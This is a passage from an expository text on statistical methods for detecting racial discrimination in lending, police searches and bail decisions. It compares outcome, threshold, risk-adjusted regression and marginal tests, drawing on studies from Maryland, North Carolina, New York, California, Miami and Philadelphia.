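Economists argued over this problem in the 1990s. Berkovec, Canner and colleagues (1994), in *Race, redlining, and residential mortgage loan performance*, applied Becker's idea to home loans insured by the Federal Housing Administration (FHA), a US government agency. If lenders held minority applicants to a stricter standard, those who got loans should have defaulted less often than similar borrowers, but they didn't. In a later exchange with critics, Berkovec and colleagues said their main result was that black borrowers defaulted more often than others,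 even after they controlled for every borrower, loan and property characteristic in the data.

Quigley (1996) argued in *Mortgage Performance and Housing Market Discrimination* that black borrowers' higher default rates were "no evidence at all" about whether lenders discriminated against black applicants. A lender can discriminate against a group even when that group's borrowers default more often. Suppose the lender in the running example follows policy 1 but makes exceptions for 50 of the 200 members of A with a 50% risk. It now discriminates against B, whose members get no such exceptions, yet B's borrowers still default more often, at 23.3% compared with 20.7%.

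The controls don't fix the test, and good enough controls would leave it unable to detect the double standard. Under policy 2, borrowers with a 10% risk default equally often in both groups, and so do borrowers with a 30% risk. The double standard lies entirely in the 400 loans to members of B with a 50% risk, which have no counterpart in A. A regression that controlled for true risk would therefore find no difference in default rates between the groups. The test can work only if lenders know something about applicants that the researchers don't, and then the groups may also differ in what only the lenders know.

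George Galster reached a similar conclusion in *Comparing Loan Performance Between Races as a Test for Discrimination*. He imagined a lender that requires a creditworthiness score of 20 from majority applicants and 25 from minority applicants, and considered four definitions of creditworthiness. Comparing defaults did not give a valid estimate of discrimination under any of them. Brueckner (1996), in *Default Rates and Mortgage Discrimination*, agreed with the critics but noted that Berkovec and colleagues had acknowledged the same points in their original paper.

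Berkovec, Canner and colleagues (1998), in *Discrimination, Competition, And Loan Performance In Fha Mortgage Lending*, then compared markets with more and less competition between lenders. Prejudice costs lenders money, so it should be more pronounced where they face few rivals, whereas statistical discrimination should not be. This comparison largely removes the problem of infra-marginality if the groups' risk distributions differ by about the same amount in both kinds of market. Berkovec and colleagues could not reject the hypothesis of no prejudice. This result is more informative than the raw default rates, but it could also mean that prejudice was about equally common in both kinds of market.

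### Drivers who respond to the police

Knowles and colleagues tried to save the outcome test with an economic model of police and drivers. Sort drivers into types by race and everything else an officer can see. A driver who carries drugs gains u if police don't search the car and loses j if they do. If police search the driver's type with probability γ, carrying is worth

(1 − γ)u − γj

on average. This is zero when γ = u/(u + j). Officers want to find drugs, but each search has a cost t, measured as a fraction of the value of a find. They gain from searching a type only if more than a share t of its members carry drugs.

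If members of some type carry drugs more often than the threshold rate t, officers will search them every time, and carrying will stop being worthwhile. If they carry less often than t, officers won't search them, and they will start carrying. The only stable result is that every type carries at exactly the rate t, with officers searching just often enough to keep it there. Every search is then a marginal case, so the average hit rate equals the threshold. The model represents prejudice as a lower cost of searching one race, which would lower that race's hit rate.

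Search rates can differ between groups without any prejudice. Suppose the penalty for being caught is 4 units, and carrying drugs undetected is worth 1 unit to drivers in one group and 2 units to drivers in another. Police must search 20% of the first group and 33% of the second to hold both to the same rate of carrying. Innocent drivers in the second group are therefore searched more often, which Knowles and colleagues themselves call unfair.

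Knowles and colleagues applied the test to nearly 1,600 searches on I-95 from January 1995 to January 1999, which the Maryland State Police had to record after a lawsuit over racial profiling. Officers found drugs in 34% of searches of black drivers and 32% of searches of white drivers, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.33). Under the model, this means the police were not prejudiced against black drivers. The hit rate for Hispanic drivers was only 11%, which suggests prejudice against them, though the data included just 97 such searches.

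Lawyers for the American Civil Liberties Union had already cited nearly equal hit rates to argue that the police had no need to search so many black drivers. In the earlier set of searches they used, the rates were 28.4% for black drivers and 28.8% for white drivers. Knowles and colleagues found this argument ironic, since in their model unprejudiced policing produces equal hit rates. The result also depends on what counts as a success. In the version published in 2001, Knowles and colleagues add that if police care only about large finds, the data would suggest bias against white drivers.

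Engel and Tillyer, cited by Simoiu and colleagues, object that the model requires every driver to know exactly how likely the police are to search him. The model also assumes that police can deter everyone. Knowles and colleagues concede in a footnote that if all the officers on a road can be busy at once, some drivers might carry drugs every time. The hit rate for those drivers would then be above the threshold, and infra-marginality would return. Dharmapala and Ross, in *Racial Bias in Motor Vehicle Searches: Additional Theory and Evidence*, built a more general model in which police often fail to observe offenders and offences come in two degrees of severity. They showed that the Maryland data fit prejudice against black men, no prejudice, or prejudice in the opposite direction, depending on which equilibrium holds.

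I-95 was also unusual. It accounted for only about a third of the state police's searches, and *Reconsidering Racial Bias in Motor Vehicle Searches* (Sanga, 2009) examined the rest.

| Searches | Hit rate, white | Hit rate, black | Hit rate, Hispanic |
|---|---|---|---|
| I-95, 1995–99 | 32.6% | 34.9% | 12.4% |
| All Maryland, 1995–99 | 35.2% | 29.4% | 10.2% |
| I-95, 1995–2006 | 27.7% | 26.1% | 7.7% |
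| Elsewhere in Maryland, 1995–2006 | 40.8% | 29.3% | 9.5% |

Sanga reproduced the original result on I-95 but found a large gap between black and white drivers elsewhere. He suggests that police may have changed their behaviour only on I-95, the main focus of the lawsuit. The locations of the searches explained only about a fifth of the gap.

Sanga follows the model in reading the gap as evidence of discrimination. But the model also implies that if searches are equally burdensome for officers everywhere, white drivers should have the same hit rate on and off I-95, and the same table shows that they don't. Sanga offers possible reasons, such as officers valuing finds on I-95 more highly. Someone who instead takes this difference as a sign that the model is wrong can't use the model to treat the racial gap as proof of a double standard, because infra-marginality could also explain that gap.

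Persico and Todd (2008), in *Hit Rates Test for Racial Bias in Motor-Vehicle Searches*, defended the approach with further evidence from Maryland. Feigenberg and Miller, in *Eliminating Racial Disparities in Vehicle Searches*, provided better support from Texas. They found that, within each racial group, troopers who search twice as many drivers find contraband about twice as often. If one trooper searches 2% of drivers and finds contraband on 0.6%, and another searches 4% and finds it on 1.2%, the extra searches succeed 30% of the time, the same rate as the first trooper's searches. Average and marginal hit rates are then close, without any need to assume that drivers calculate their odds. The comparison requires the two troopers to meet similar drivers and to be about equally good at judging them.

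Comparing marginal cases can also mislead. In *Outcome Tests for Policies*, Lee, Pai and Vohra (2021) consider a police department that publicly commits to a search policy, knowing that drivers will respond. The officers in the earlier model take drivers' behaviour as given, but this department also counts deterrence as a benefit of searching. If searches deter one group more than another, an unprejudiced department may search the first group on less suspicion, making its marginal searches of that group less likely to succeed.

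Lee and colleagues derive a corrected test, but it requires estimating how much each group's behaviour would change if the threshold moved, which they admit is hard. Deterrence is also an uncomfortable excuse, because innocent members of the more easily deterred group undergo the extra searches.

### Comparing officers of different races

Anwar and Fang (2006), in *An Alternative Test of Racial Prejudice in Motor Vehicle Searches*, compared officers of different races. Some groups of officers may be more inclined to search than others. But if none is prejudiced, the group that searches white drivers more often should also search black drivers more often, and should have the lower hit rate with both. If the groups' ranking on either rate reverses between white and black drivers, this suggests that at least one group applies different standards depending on the driver's race.

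Suppose the lender's 2,000 applicants are instead drivers, and the percentages are their chances of carrying contraband. Two sets of officers, X and Y, meet the same mix of drivers.

| Thresholds | X search, A | X search, B | Y search, A | Y search, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X use 20%, Y use 40% | 60% | 90% | 30% | 70% |
| X use 60% for A and 20% for B, Y use 40% | 10% | 90% | 30% | 70% |
| Both use 60% for A and 20% for B | 10% | 90% | 10% | 90% |

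In the first row, X search both groups more often than Y do, so the order is the same for both groups and the test detects no double standard. In the second row, Y search members of A more often than X do, but X search members of B more often, which reveals a double standard without showing who applies it.

This test avoids infra-marginality because it compares how different officers treat the same group of drivers, rather than comparing one group with another. But it finds nothing in the last row, where both sets of officers are biased against B in the same way. It can also miss a double standard that only one set of officers applies, if the difference is too small to reverse the order. As Gaebler and Goel put it, the method can identify only relative disparities between officers of different races.

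Anwar and Fang applied the test to the Florida Highway Patrol. Officers of different races behaved differently, but they found no sign that some were more prejudiced than others. The economist Patrick Mason then used a different test on data from the same force and found bias against black men and Latino drivers among officers of every race, and no bias against white men among officers of any race. The two findings are compatible because Anwar and Fang's test can't detect a prejudice that all officers share.

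## Tests that look for a double standard directly

A group's search rate and hit rate both depend on the threshold officers use and on how risk varies among the group's members. Three newer methods try to separate the effect of the threshold from the effect of this variation in risk. The threshold test estimates the thresholds with a statistical model, risk-adjusted regression compares decisions about people with the same estimated risk, and the robust outcome test combines the benchmark and outcome tests. Sharad Goel helped develop all three, and some of the sharpest criticism of the threshold test comes from his later papers.

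### The threshold test

Simoiu and colleagues model a traffic stop in three steps:

1. The officer judges the probability p that the driver has contraband.
2. The officer searches if p is at or above a threshold t, which may differ by race and by police department.
3. The search finds contraband with probability p.

An analyst sees only the search rate and the hit rate, and these don't determine the threshold t. Suppose police search 10% of a group's drivers and find contraband in 30% of the searches. These rates could arise if every searched driver had a 30% risk and the threshold was 30%. They could also arise if half the searched drivers had a 10% risk, half had a 50% risk, and the threshold was 10%.

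To narrow the possibilities, the test assumes that risk within each group follows a beta distribution, a smooth curve between 0% and 100% described by the group's average risk and how tightly its members' risks cluster around that average. The threshold is a third unknown, so each race in each department has three unknowns but only two observed rates.

The test makes up the difference by pooling departments. It assumes that race and department contribute separately to each curve:

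log odds of average risk = race term + department term,

log of concentration = race term + department term.

Each threshold can still take any value. The curves now require 206 numbers and the thresholds 400, for a total of 606 unknowns. If a group's curves are related across the state, departments that search many of the group's members and departments that search few provide information about different parts of the same pattern. The model also assumes that departments broadly resemble one another, which pulls a department's estimates for a group towards the state average when it has made few stops of that group.

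Pooling requires several groups and several departments. The invented lender has two groups and no other lenders to pool with. That leaves six unknowns and only four rates to estimate them from, so an auditor couldn't use the threshold test on it.

### Searches in North Carolina

Simoiu and colleagues applied the test to 4.5 million stops by the 100 largest local departments in North Carolina from 2009 to 2014. They left out the state patrol, which searched far less often than other forces.

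| Driver's race | Search rate | Hit rate | Inferred threshold | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 3.1% | 32% | 15% | 14% to 16% |
| Black | 5.4% | 29% | 7% | 3% to 10% |
| Hispanic | 4.1% | 19% | 6% | 5% to 8% |
| Asian | 1.7% | 26% | 13% | 11% to 16% |

The hit rates for black and white drivers differed by only three points, but the inferred threshold for white drivers was about twice as high as the one for black drivers. The benchmark and outcome tests both pointed to bias against black drivers in 57 departments and contradicted each other in 42. The threshold test gave more consistent results, with lower thresholds for black and Hispanic drivers than for white drivers in nearly every department.

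Raleigh was one of the places where the simpler tests disagreed. Police there searched 4% of black drivers and 2% of white drivers, and found contraband in 16% of searches of black drivers and 13% of searches of white drivers. The outcome test indicated bias against white drivers. The threshold test estimated thresholds of 6% for black drivers and 9% for white drivers, which suggests bias against black drivers. In the model, a black driver was four times as likely as a white driver to have a risk above 20%, and these high-risk drivers raised the hit rate for black drivers despite their lower threshold.

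Simoiu and colleagues give three reasons to believe the threshold test here. First, all three tests indicate bias against Hispanic drivers in Raleigh, which makes the outcome test's result for black drivers the exception. Second, bias against white drivers would contradict earlier research on traffic stops. Neither is strong evidence about how Raleigh's officers treated black drivers. The third reason is better because it relies on evidence from outside the model that would explain the model's high-risk drivers. Stops of black drivers were three times as likely to end in a search because the officer had seen suspected contraband, and such searches succeeded 52% of the time across the data.

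### How much depends on the model?

The researchers checked whether the statewide result held up when they analyzed the data in other ways. They ran the test separately by year, time of day, and the driver's age and sex, and the thresholds for black and Hispanic drivers were below those for white drivers in every case. They were also concerned that officers may search people on probation, or people they have just arrested, on little or no suspicion. So they reran the test using only searches that officers had justified by probable cause, and excluded those that a driver's probation might have triggered. The thresholds for black and Hispanic drivers were still lower, at 8% and 21%, compared with 40% for white drivers and 38% for Asian drivers, though the exact levels shouldn't be taken too literally.

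They also replaced race with the day of the week, and then with the season, and found only small differences in the thresholds. This is reassuring, because it shows that the test doesn't find a double standard everywhere. But these comparisons were easy, since drivers stopped on Tuesdays probably have much the same spread of risk as drivers stopped on Thursdays. It is harder to compare groups whose risks are spread differently.

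Jung and colleagues object that the thresholds depend on the model's assumed structure as well as the data, and that many practitioners lack the statistical training to run the test properly. Gaebler and Goel also say that the estimates are sensitive to the exact form of the model.

The fitted model reproduced North Carolina's search rates almost perfectly and its hit rates to within about three percentage points. This close match can't show that the curves have the right shape, because different curves with different thresholds can produce identical rates. The results also depend on the pooling assumption. If the difference in risk between black and white drivers varied from town to town in a way the model doesn't allow, some of that variation could appear in the estimates as differences in thresholds.

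Officers may also have good reasons to use different thresholds. They might search for cocaine on weaker evidence than for marijuana, and the data don't record what they suspected. Or they might search everyone more readily in heavily policed neighbourhoods, where a search takes less effort. Simoiu and colleagues warn that the test could then indicate discrimination where there is none. Gaebler and Goel describe a similar pattern, in which officers use a lower threshold in neighbourhoods with many minority residents. They treat it as discrimination, which an analyst could miss by controlling for neighbourhood. The two papers disagree about whether the police have a good reason for this behaviour.

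### Risk-adjusted regression

If an analyst has detailed records on individuals, there is a more direct approach. Jung and colleagues estimate each person's risk and then compare how often decision makers took the same action against equally risky members of different groups. The method has three steps:

1. Use all the available information, including race and sex, to estimate each person's risk.
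2. Fit a regression that predicts the decision from the person's group and estimated risk alone.
3. Check how much the answer could change if the risk estimates are wrong.

The regression in step 2 has the form

log odds of the adverse decision = θ_g + f(estimated risk),

where f is a curve that the analyst chooses and θ_g is the extra amount for members of group g. If θ_g is zero, the group fares the same as the comparison group at equal risk. If it is 0.7, its members face about twice the odds of the adverse decision.

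Step 1 includes race because leaving it out can make the risk estimates wrong for a whole group, as leaving out sex did for women's COMPAS scores. The comparison in step 2 would then be wrong as well.

Risk-adjusted regression addresses included-variable bias, the problem of controlling for too much. Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues, in *Measuring Disparate Impact in Human and Machine Decisions*, illustrate the problem with a simplified version of the *Griggs* case, in which the employer promotes only people with a high-school diploma and favours those with more experience. Suppose 60% of white workers and 40% of black workers have a diploma, experience is the same in both groups, and the employer promotes half of the diploma holders. It promotes 30% of white workers and 20% of black workers. A regression that controls for experience and the diploma shows no racial gap, while one that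 controls only for experience shows the full 10-point gap. The second result is right if the diploma has nothing to do with the job. In risk-adjusted regression, the diploma counts only as far as it predicts performance, so the analyst doesn't have to decide whether to include it.

The same approach exposes the invented lender that scores people by neighbourhood, which the simpler tests could miss. Among applicants with the same true risk, the approval rates are:

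| True risk | Approved in A | Approved in B |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100% | 100% |
| 30% | 87% | 30% |
| 50% | 60% | 10% |
| 70% | 20% | 0% |

Comparing people at equal risk also avoids infra-marginality, since the analyst no longer averages over everyone past the threshold. But θ_g is still a kind of average. If a lender were stricter with B at low risks and more generous at high ones, the two differences could cancel out.

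The method also needs a clear goal for the decision. If officers care more about finding a weapon near a school than elsewhere, the chance of finding one doesn't fully measure the value of a search. An analyst could control for distance to a school, but Jung and colleagues acknowledge that this can again hide some of the unjustified disparity.

### Frisks in New York

Jung and colleagues tested the method on 2.2 million stops of pedestrians by New York police between 2008 and 2011. Officers may frisk someone they have stopped if they think the person is carrying a weapon, so a frisk has a clear purpose, and the records show whether it turned up a weapon. Officers frisked 44% of the white people they stopped, 57% of the black people and 58% of the Hispanic people. Black and Hispanic people had about 1.7 times the odds of being frisked that white people had. Controlling for everything officers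 had recorded before the frisk reduced the ratio to about 1.2.

The researchers trained a risk model on frisks from the first two years and applied it to everyone stopped in the next two. By its estimates, 2.7% of the white people had a weapon, compared with 1.5% of the black people. Differences in estimated risk therefore can't explain why officers frisked white people less often. When the researchers compared people with similar estimated risk, the racial gaps were substantially larger than in the ordinary regression. The gaps remained after the researchers allowed for different policies in different places.

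A simulation based on the same records showed why the two regressions differ. In the simulated stops, race had no direct influence on the decision to frisk, but officers relied on facts that were more common among black and Hispanic people and poorly predicted who had a weapon. At equal risk, black people had 1.6 times the odds of a frisk and Hispanic people 1.7 times. The ordinary regression found almost no gap, while risk-adjusted regression recovered both figures. So a gap at equal risk doesn't prove that officers considered race. In a disparate impact claim, it is relevant to whether a legitimate goal justifies the practice.

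### What the analyst can't see

Risk-adjusted regression depends on accurate estimates of risk, but officers notice things they don't write down, such as suspicious answers to questions. Among people who look alike in the records, those whom officers frisked were probably more likely to have a weapon, so a model trained on frisks overestimates the risk of people who weren't frisked.

In lending, the error is in the opposite direction. Suppose an analyst studying policy 1 knows only whether applicants live in North or South, the areas in the redlining example, and estimates each area's risk from its borrowers. The lender approves nobody in the South with a risk above 30%, so every borrower there has a risk of exactly 30%. The analyst would estimate the South's average risk at 30%, when it is actually 54%. Comparing applicants with the same estimated risk would then mean comparing applicants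 from the same area, which gives a small but false sign of bias against B.

In step 3 of the method, the analyst tests how wrong the estimates would have to be to change the conclusion. In the 2019 version of the paper, the analyst assumes there is one hidden yes-or-no fact about each person, such as whether they gave a suspicious answer. The analyst chooses how common it is, how much it raises the odds of a frisk and how much it raises the odds of finding a weapon. The New York gaps appeared to remain even when the hidden fact was assumed to have a fairly large influence.

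Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues, in *Mitigating Included- and Omitted-Variable Bias in Estimates of Disparate Impact*, a later version, reduce these choices to one number, ε. It limits the average distance between true and estimated risk:

(1/n) Σ |true risk − estimated risk| ≤ ε.

A computer looks for the largest and smallest disparities that true risks within this limit could produce. The true risks must also fit the data. In Jung and colleagues' example of police searches, the average true risk of the people searched in each group must match that group's hit rate. If the smallest possible disparity is still above zero, errors of that size can't account for the whole observed disparity.

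The analyst still has to choose ε, and a reasonable value depends on the setting. In the example with only North and South, the estimates are off by 19 percentage points on average, so the range is certain to include the true value only if ε is at least that large. For New York frisks, an average error of one percentage point would be large, because only about 2% of the people frisked had a weapon.

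### The robust outcome test

Many police forces publish little more than search rates and hit rates (the share of searches that succeed). Gaebler and Goel propose a test that requires only these two rates for each group. It indicates bias against a group if officers search the group more often and those searches succeed less often. In lending, it indicates bias if the lender approves the group less often and the group's borrowers repay more often. Any other combination is inconclusive.

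A lower approval rate for group B has an innocent explanation if B is riskier, and a higher repayment rate among B's borrowers has one if B is safer. If one group is consistently riskier than the other, both explanations can't be true, so finding both patterns is evidence that the lender holds B to a stricter standard.

"Consistent" here means that the monotone likelihood ratio property holds. Among people with the same true risk, the share who belong to B must only rise or only fall as that risk increases. In the running example, B makes up 20% of applicants with a 10% risk, 40% of those with a 30% risk, 67% at 50% and 75% at 70%, so the condition holds.

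Gaebler and Goel's proof, restated for lending, concerns a lender that approves applicants from group A if their default risk is below t_A and applicants from group B if theirs is below t_B. The lender is stricter with B if t_B < t_A. The proof shows that if t_B ≥ t_A instead, the two tests can't both point to bias against B.

1. Let h(r) be the share of B's members who have risk r, divided by the share of A's members who do. Under the condition, h only rises or only falls as r increases. If it rises, B is the riskier group.
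2. Suppose B is riskier. Then at any cut-off, the share of B below it is no larger than the share of A. If h is at most 1 at the cut-off, it is at most 1 everywhere below, so B has no more than its share of low-risk people. If h is above 1 at the cut-off, it is above 1 everywhere higher up, so B has more people above the cut-off and fewer below.
3. The same reasoning applies within the set of people below the cut-off. B's members there lean towards the riskier end, so their average risk is at least as high as that of A's members.
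4. Now apply A's cut-off to both groups. By step 3, B's borrowers repay no more often than A's. Raising B's cut-off to t_B only adds riskier borrowers. So B can't have the higher repayment rate, and the outcome test doesn't point to bias against B.
5. Suppose instead that B is the safer group. Step 2 then works in reverse, and at A's cut-off the lender approves at least as large a share of B as of A. Raising B's cut-off only adds approvals. So B can't have the lower approval rate, and the benchmark test doesn't point to bias against B.

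In both cases, one of the tests does not indicate bias against B. If both tests indicate it, the lender is stricter with B.

Gaebler and Goel also prove a more general version, in which decision makers don't have to follow an exact threshold. They only need to become less likely to approve people as risk rises, and to respond to risk in a similar way for both groups. The outcome can also be an amount of money, such as the profit on a loan.

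### When the two tests agree and are both wrong

The condition does a lot of work in this proof. The red and blue drivers invented by Simoiu and colleagues show what can happen without it. Police search red drivers more often and those searches succeed less often, so the robust outcome test indicates bias against red drivers. Two sets of curves and thresholds fit the same search and hit rates:

| | First possibility | Second possibility |
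|---|---|---|
| Average risk, red | 35% | 35% |
| Average risk, blue | 39% | 34% |
| Standard deviation, red | 8.7 points | 8.5 points |
| Standard deviation, blue | 9.3 points | 17.6 points |
| Threshold, red | 30% | 30% |
| Threshold, blue | 30% + 5% = 35% | 30% − 5% = 25% |
| Who faces the lower threshold? | Red drivers | Blue drivers |

All four curves are beta distributions. Gaebler and Goel show that two such curves meet the condition exactly when they cross once. The curves in the first possibility cross once, and the test gives the right answer. In the second, blue drivers' risks are far more spread out, so blue drivers are over-represented among both the safest and the riskiest drivers. Their share therefore falls and then rises with risk, the condition fails, and the test indicates that the police favour the group they are actually treating worse.

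The test can also find a double standard when there is none. Gaebler and Goel's 2024 preprint gives the example of a bank that requires every applicant to have at least a 50% chance of repaying. It lends to 50% of the red group, whose borrowers repay 62% of the time, and to 38% of the blue group, whose borrowers repay 67% of the time. Both tests wrongly suggest that the bank is stricter with the blue group, because that group's risks are again more spread out.

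Search and hit rates can't show which of these situations an analyst is in, so evidence for the condition must come from other sources. Gaebler and Goel estimated risks for applicants to an online lender, defendants in Broward County, pedestrians stopped in New York and law-school applicants. The condition held approximately, but not exactly, in all four groups. They then simulated decisions with many combinations of thresholds. When the robust outcome test indicated bias, it nearly always identified the right group, while the ordinary outcome test often indicated bias against the group that decision makers favoured.

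This is good evidence, but it has the usual weakness that Gaebler and Goel estimated the risks from recorded data, whereas the condition depends on everything the decision makers knew. If officers can read one group's behaviour better than another's, that difference may not appear in the records.

The robust outcome test also often fails to detect a double standard when base rates differ widely. If B is much riskier than A, a lender can be moderately stricter with B and still see B's borrowers default more often. The result is then inconclusive, as it was for many of the simulated law-school decisions.

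### Searches in California

The version of the paper published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in March 2025 applies the test to California, where state law requires police to record the details of every stop. Gaebler and Goel used 2.8 million stops from 2022 by 56 agencies, each with at least 1,000 stops of black, Hispanic and white people. They left out stops made because of a warrant or someone's probation or parole.

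The test indicated bias against black people in 33 agencies and against Hispanic people in 32, and it was inconclusive for nearly all the rest. The ordinary outcome test indicated that about a third of the agencies were biased against white people relative to black people.

Chance may explain how some of these agencies were classified, because the count depends only on the direction of the gaps in search and hit rates. But chance alone should have produced about as many agencies that seemed biased against white people, and there were hardly any. The statewide pattern is therefore more convincing than the result for any single agency.

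A failure of the monotonicity condition is harder to rule out. Officers in California record many details only when they search someone, so Gaebler and Goel couldn't estimate risk well enough to check. They rely on the New York data instead, even though those stops involved pedestrians and the California ones mostly involved vehicles. They also point out that widespread bias against white people would contradict much earlier research. That is a reason to distrust the ordinary outcome test, but using it as proof that the new test is right would be circular.

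Even if the test is right, it doesn't measure how far apart the thresholds are. It also covers only the decision to search. If officers stop black drivers on weaker grounds, that is a separate problem, and it changes the mix of drivers they then consider searching.

### The test on the invented lender

The running example meets the condition, and its approval and repayment rates have no sampling error, so the robust outcome test should perform at its best here.

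| | Approved, A | Approved, B | Repaid, A | Repaid, B | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy 1 | 70% | 30% | 81.4% | 76.7% | Inconclusive |
| Policy 2 | 70% | 70% | 81.4% | 61.4% | Inconclusive |
| Policy 3 | 100% | 30% | 70% | 76.7% | Bias against B |
| Neighbourhood score | 80% | 20% | 76% | 76% | Inconclusive |

For policy 1, which has a single threshold, an inconclusive result is correct.

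The test misses the double standard in policy 2 because the approval rates are equal. If the lender refused one more member of A, the test would indicate bias against A. A lender can always pass by equalising its approval rates, however far apart its thresholds are. The neighbourhood lender also passes, but because its repayment rates are equal.

Under Policy 3, the test indicates bias against B. One could call this a false alarm, because the lender applied the same 40% cut-off to every score.

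A failure based on the scores would be a false alarm, and the proof doesn't rule it out. Everyone in A scores 30%, while members of B score from 10% to 70%. B's share of applicants is 100% at a score of 10%, one sixth at 30%, and 100% at 50% and 70%. Because this share falls and then rises, the scores fail the condition even though the true risks meet it.

But Gaebler and Goel define a double standard by true risk, given the information available to the decision maker. If a bank applies a single threshold to scores that underestimate one group's risk, they count this as a double standard, even if the bank didn't intend it. Policy 3 differs in that its scores are calibrated, but the same reasoning applies. By this definition, the test is right, because the lender could see which members of A had a 50% or 70% risk and approved them while refusing members of B with the same risks.

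It would be wrong about a lender that really knew nothing about the individual members of A, because that lender would have the same approval and repayment rates as the lender under policy 3 without applying a double standard. An auditor could use risk-adjusted regression to tell the two lenders apart, but only with the information that the policy 3 lender chose to ignore.

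## Bail decisions and cases at the margin

Becker's outcome test depends on marginal cases, but records of loans or searches rarely show which cases these are. Marginal cases are easier to identify in bail records because many courts assign defendants to judges almost at random, and some judges are much more lenient than others. A defendant whom one judge would release and another would detain is near the margin.

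### How strict and lenient judges reveal the margin

Suppose the 2,000 people in the running example are defendants, and each person's percentage is the chance that police will arrest them again if a judge releases them. A strict judge detains everyone at 40% or more, and a lenient judge detains everyone at 60% or more. Since the court assigns cases at random, both judges see the same mix of people.

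| | A, strict judge | A, lenient judge | B, strict judge | B, lenient judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Released, as a share of all defendants | 70% | 90% | 30% | 70% |
| Released and rearrested, as a share of all defendants | 13% | 23% | 7% | 27% |

In group A, the lenient judge releases 20 more people out of every 100, which leads to 10 more rearrests. In group B, the lenient judge releases 40 more, which leads to 20 more rearrests. In both groups, half of the extra people released are rearrested:

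marginal rearrest rate = difference in rearrests / difference in releases.

The marginal rates are equal because each judge uses a single threshold. The strict judge's average rates still differ, at 19% in A and 23% in B, because of infra-marginality.

Now suppose both judges accept more risk from A. The strict judge detains members of A only if their risk is at least 60%, and the lenient judge releases all of them. The marginal members of A then have a 70% risk, compared with 50% for B. A higher marginal rate means judges are more generous to that group.

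The method requires that judges affect rearrests only through release, and that the lenient judge release everyone the strict judge would. Suppose the original lenient judge detains 50 members of A whom the strict judge would release, each with a 10% risk of rearrest. The formula then gives a marginal rate of 63%, although nobody the judges disagree about has a risk above 50%.

### Miami and Philadelphia

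*Racial Bias in Bail Decisions* (Arnold, Dobbie and Yang, 2018) applies this idea to 162,836 cases in Philadelphia and 93,417 in Miami-Dade. In the Philadelphia data, seven full-time bail judges rotated through morning, afternoon and night shifts. In Miami-Dade, 170 trial judges covered weekend bail hearings once or twice a year. Bail hearings in most places last a few minutes and take place by video.

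The researchers measured how lenient each defendant's judge was in that judge's other cases, after adjusting for the court and the time of the hearing. They did this separately for black and white defendants, so a judge could count as lenient with one group and strict with the other. Moving from the strictest judge to the most lenient raised the chance of release by 54 percentage points. Defendants' records strongly predicted whether they were released but didn't predict how lenient their judge was, as one would expect if assignment was close to random.

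Release raised the chance that a marginal defendant would be rearrested before the case ended. The increase was 23.6 percentage points for white defendants and 1.4 points for black defendants. Someone in jail can't normally be rearrested, so these increases are roughly the two groups' marginal rearrest rates. The gap of 22.2 points suggests that judges were much stricter with black defendants. The gap was 23.1 points under a second method, which gives every judge equal weight.

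The direction of this result is more certain than its size. The p-value of 0.027 for the first estimate implies a 95% interval from about 3 to 42 points. Arnold and colleagues found gaps in the same direction for drug, property and violent crime, but only the property crime gap was statistically significant. If police are quicker to rearrest black defendants who offend, the true gap in offending at the margin would be even larger.

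Simpler tests on the same records showed no bias against black defendants. Among all released defendants, black defendants were 1.9 percentage points more likely to be rearrested than white ones, which would suggest bias against white defendants if anything. The researchers also found no sign of bias using either the test that Knowles and colleagues had used on Maryland searches or Anwar and Fang's comparison of officers of different races.

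The researchers think exaggerated stereotypes influenced judges more than hostility did. Both black and white judges were stricter with black defendants, and the gap was larger among part-time and inexperienced judges, who are more likely to rely on crude rules of thumb. They call this evidence suggestive, which seems right, since judges can absorb prejudice against their own group.

About 18% of all defendants in the data were rearrested, but almost none of the marginal black defendants were. They were safer than the average released black defendant. If judges had ranked people correctly by risk, the marginal defendants would have been the riskiest of those released. So if the estimate is roughly right, judges were making serious mistakes about which black defendants were dangerous.

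### When judges care about something else

Canay, Mogstad and Mountjoy (2020), in *On the Use of Outcome Tests for Detecting Bias in Decision Making*, object that an analyst who knows marginal outcomes perfectly may still learn little about bias from them. A judge may weigh things besides rearrest, such as whether a defendant would lose a job or leave children without care. The highest risk the judge accepts then varies from defendant to defendant, and the marginal defendants of two groups may differ in more than race.

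Suppose a judge believes that jail does less harm to people with many previous arrests, so she accepts less risk from them. She applies the same rule to both races. Suppose also that a white defendant is riskier than a black defendant with the same number of previous arrests, perhaps because police arrest black people on weaker grounds.

| Previous arrests | Highest risk the judge accepts | Risk, white defendants | Risk, black defendants |
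|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | 30% | 10% |
| 1 | 60% | 40% | 20% |
| 2 | 50% | 50% | 30% |
| 3 | 40% | 60% | 40% |
| 4 | 30% | 70% | 50% |

The judge releases white defendants with up to two previous arrests and black defendants with up to three. The marginal white defendant has a 50% risk and the marginal black defendant a 40% risk, so the outcome test indicates bias against black defendants. Yet she accepts the same risk from a black and a white defendant with the same record. This would happen even if previous arrests were equally common in both groups.

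The test can also miss a real preference. Suppose the judge favoured black defendants and accepted 20 points more risk from them at every level of the table. She would release those with up to four previous arrests, and the marginal risk would be 50% in both groups, so she would pass the test.

Canay and colleagues prove that the test can indicate bias where there is none, miss bias that exists, or identify the wrong group as the favoured one. Better data on marginal defendants doesn't prevent these errors, because they come from inferring the judge's preferences from the defendants' outcomes.

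Their remedy is to assume that each judge has one threshold per race, which doesn't vary with anything the analyst can't see. The gap between marginal outcomes then exactly equals the gap between thresholds. This is a strong assumption for bail, because it rules out concern for a defendant's job or family, prejudice against a way of speaking, and prediction errors that are worse for some kinds of people than others. It is more believable for a loan officer with a clear financial goal and good records of past loans.

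In an unpublished correction, Arnold, Dobbie and Yang redefined bias as a difference in the benefit a judge sees in releasing the marginal white and the marginal black defendant, which makes the test valid by definition. But those two defendants may have different records, as they do in the table, so the comparison may not isolate race.

### What unequal margins can still rule out

Hull (2021) replies in *What Marginal Outcome Tests Can Tell Us About Racially Biased Decision-Making* that the test is informative about a different claim, namely that a judge predicts misconduct accurately from race and whatever else she notices, and releases everyone whose predicted risk is at or below one threshold t. If she does, a share t of the people exactly at the threshold will commit misconduct, regardless of race. If the marginal rates differ by race, she can't be deciding this way, no matter what information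 she had.

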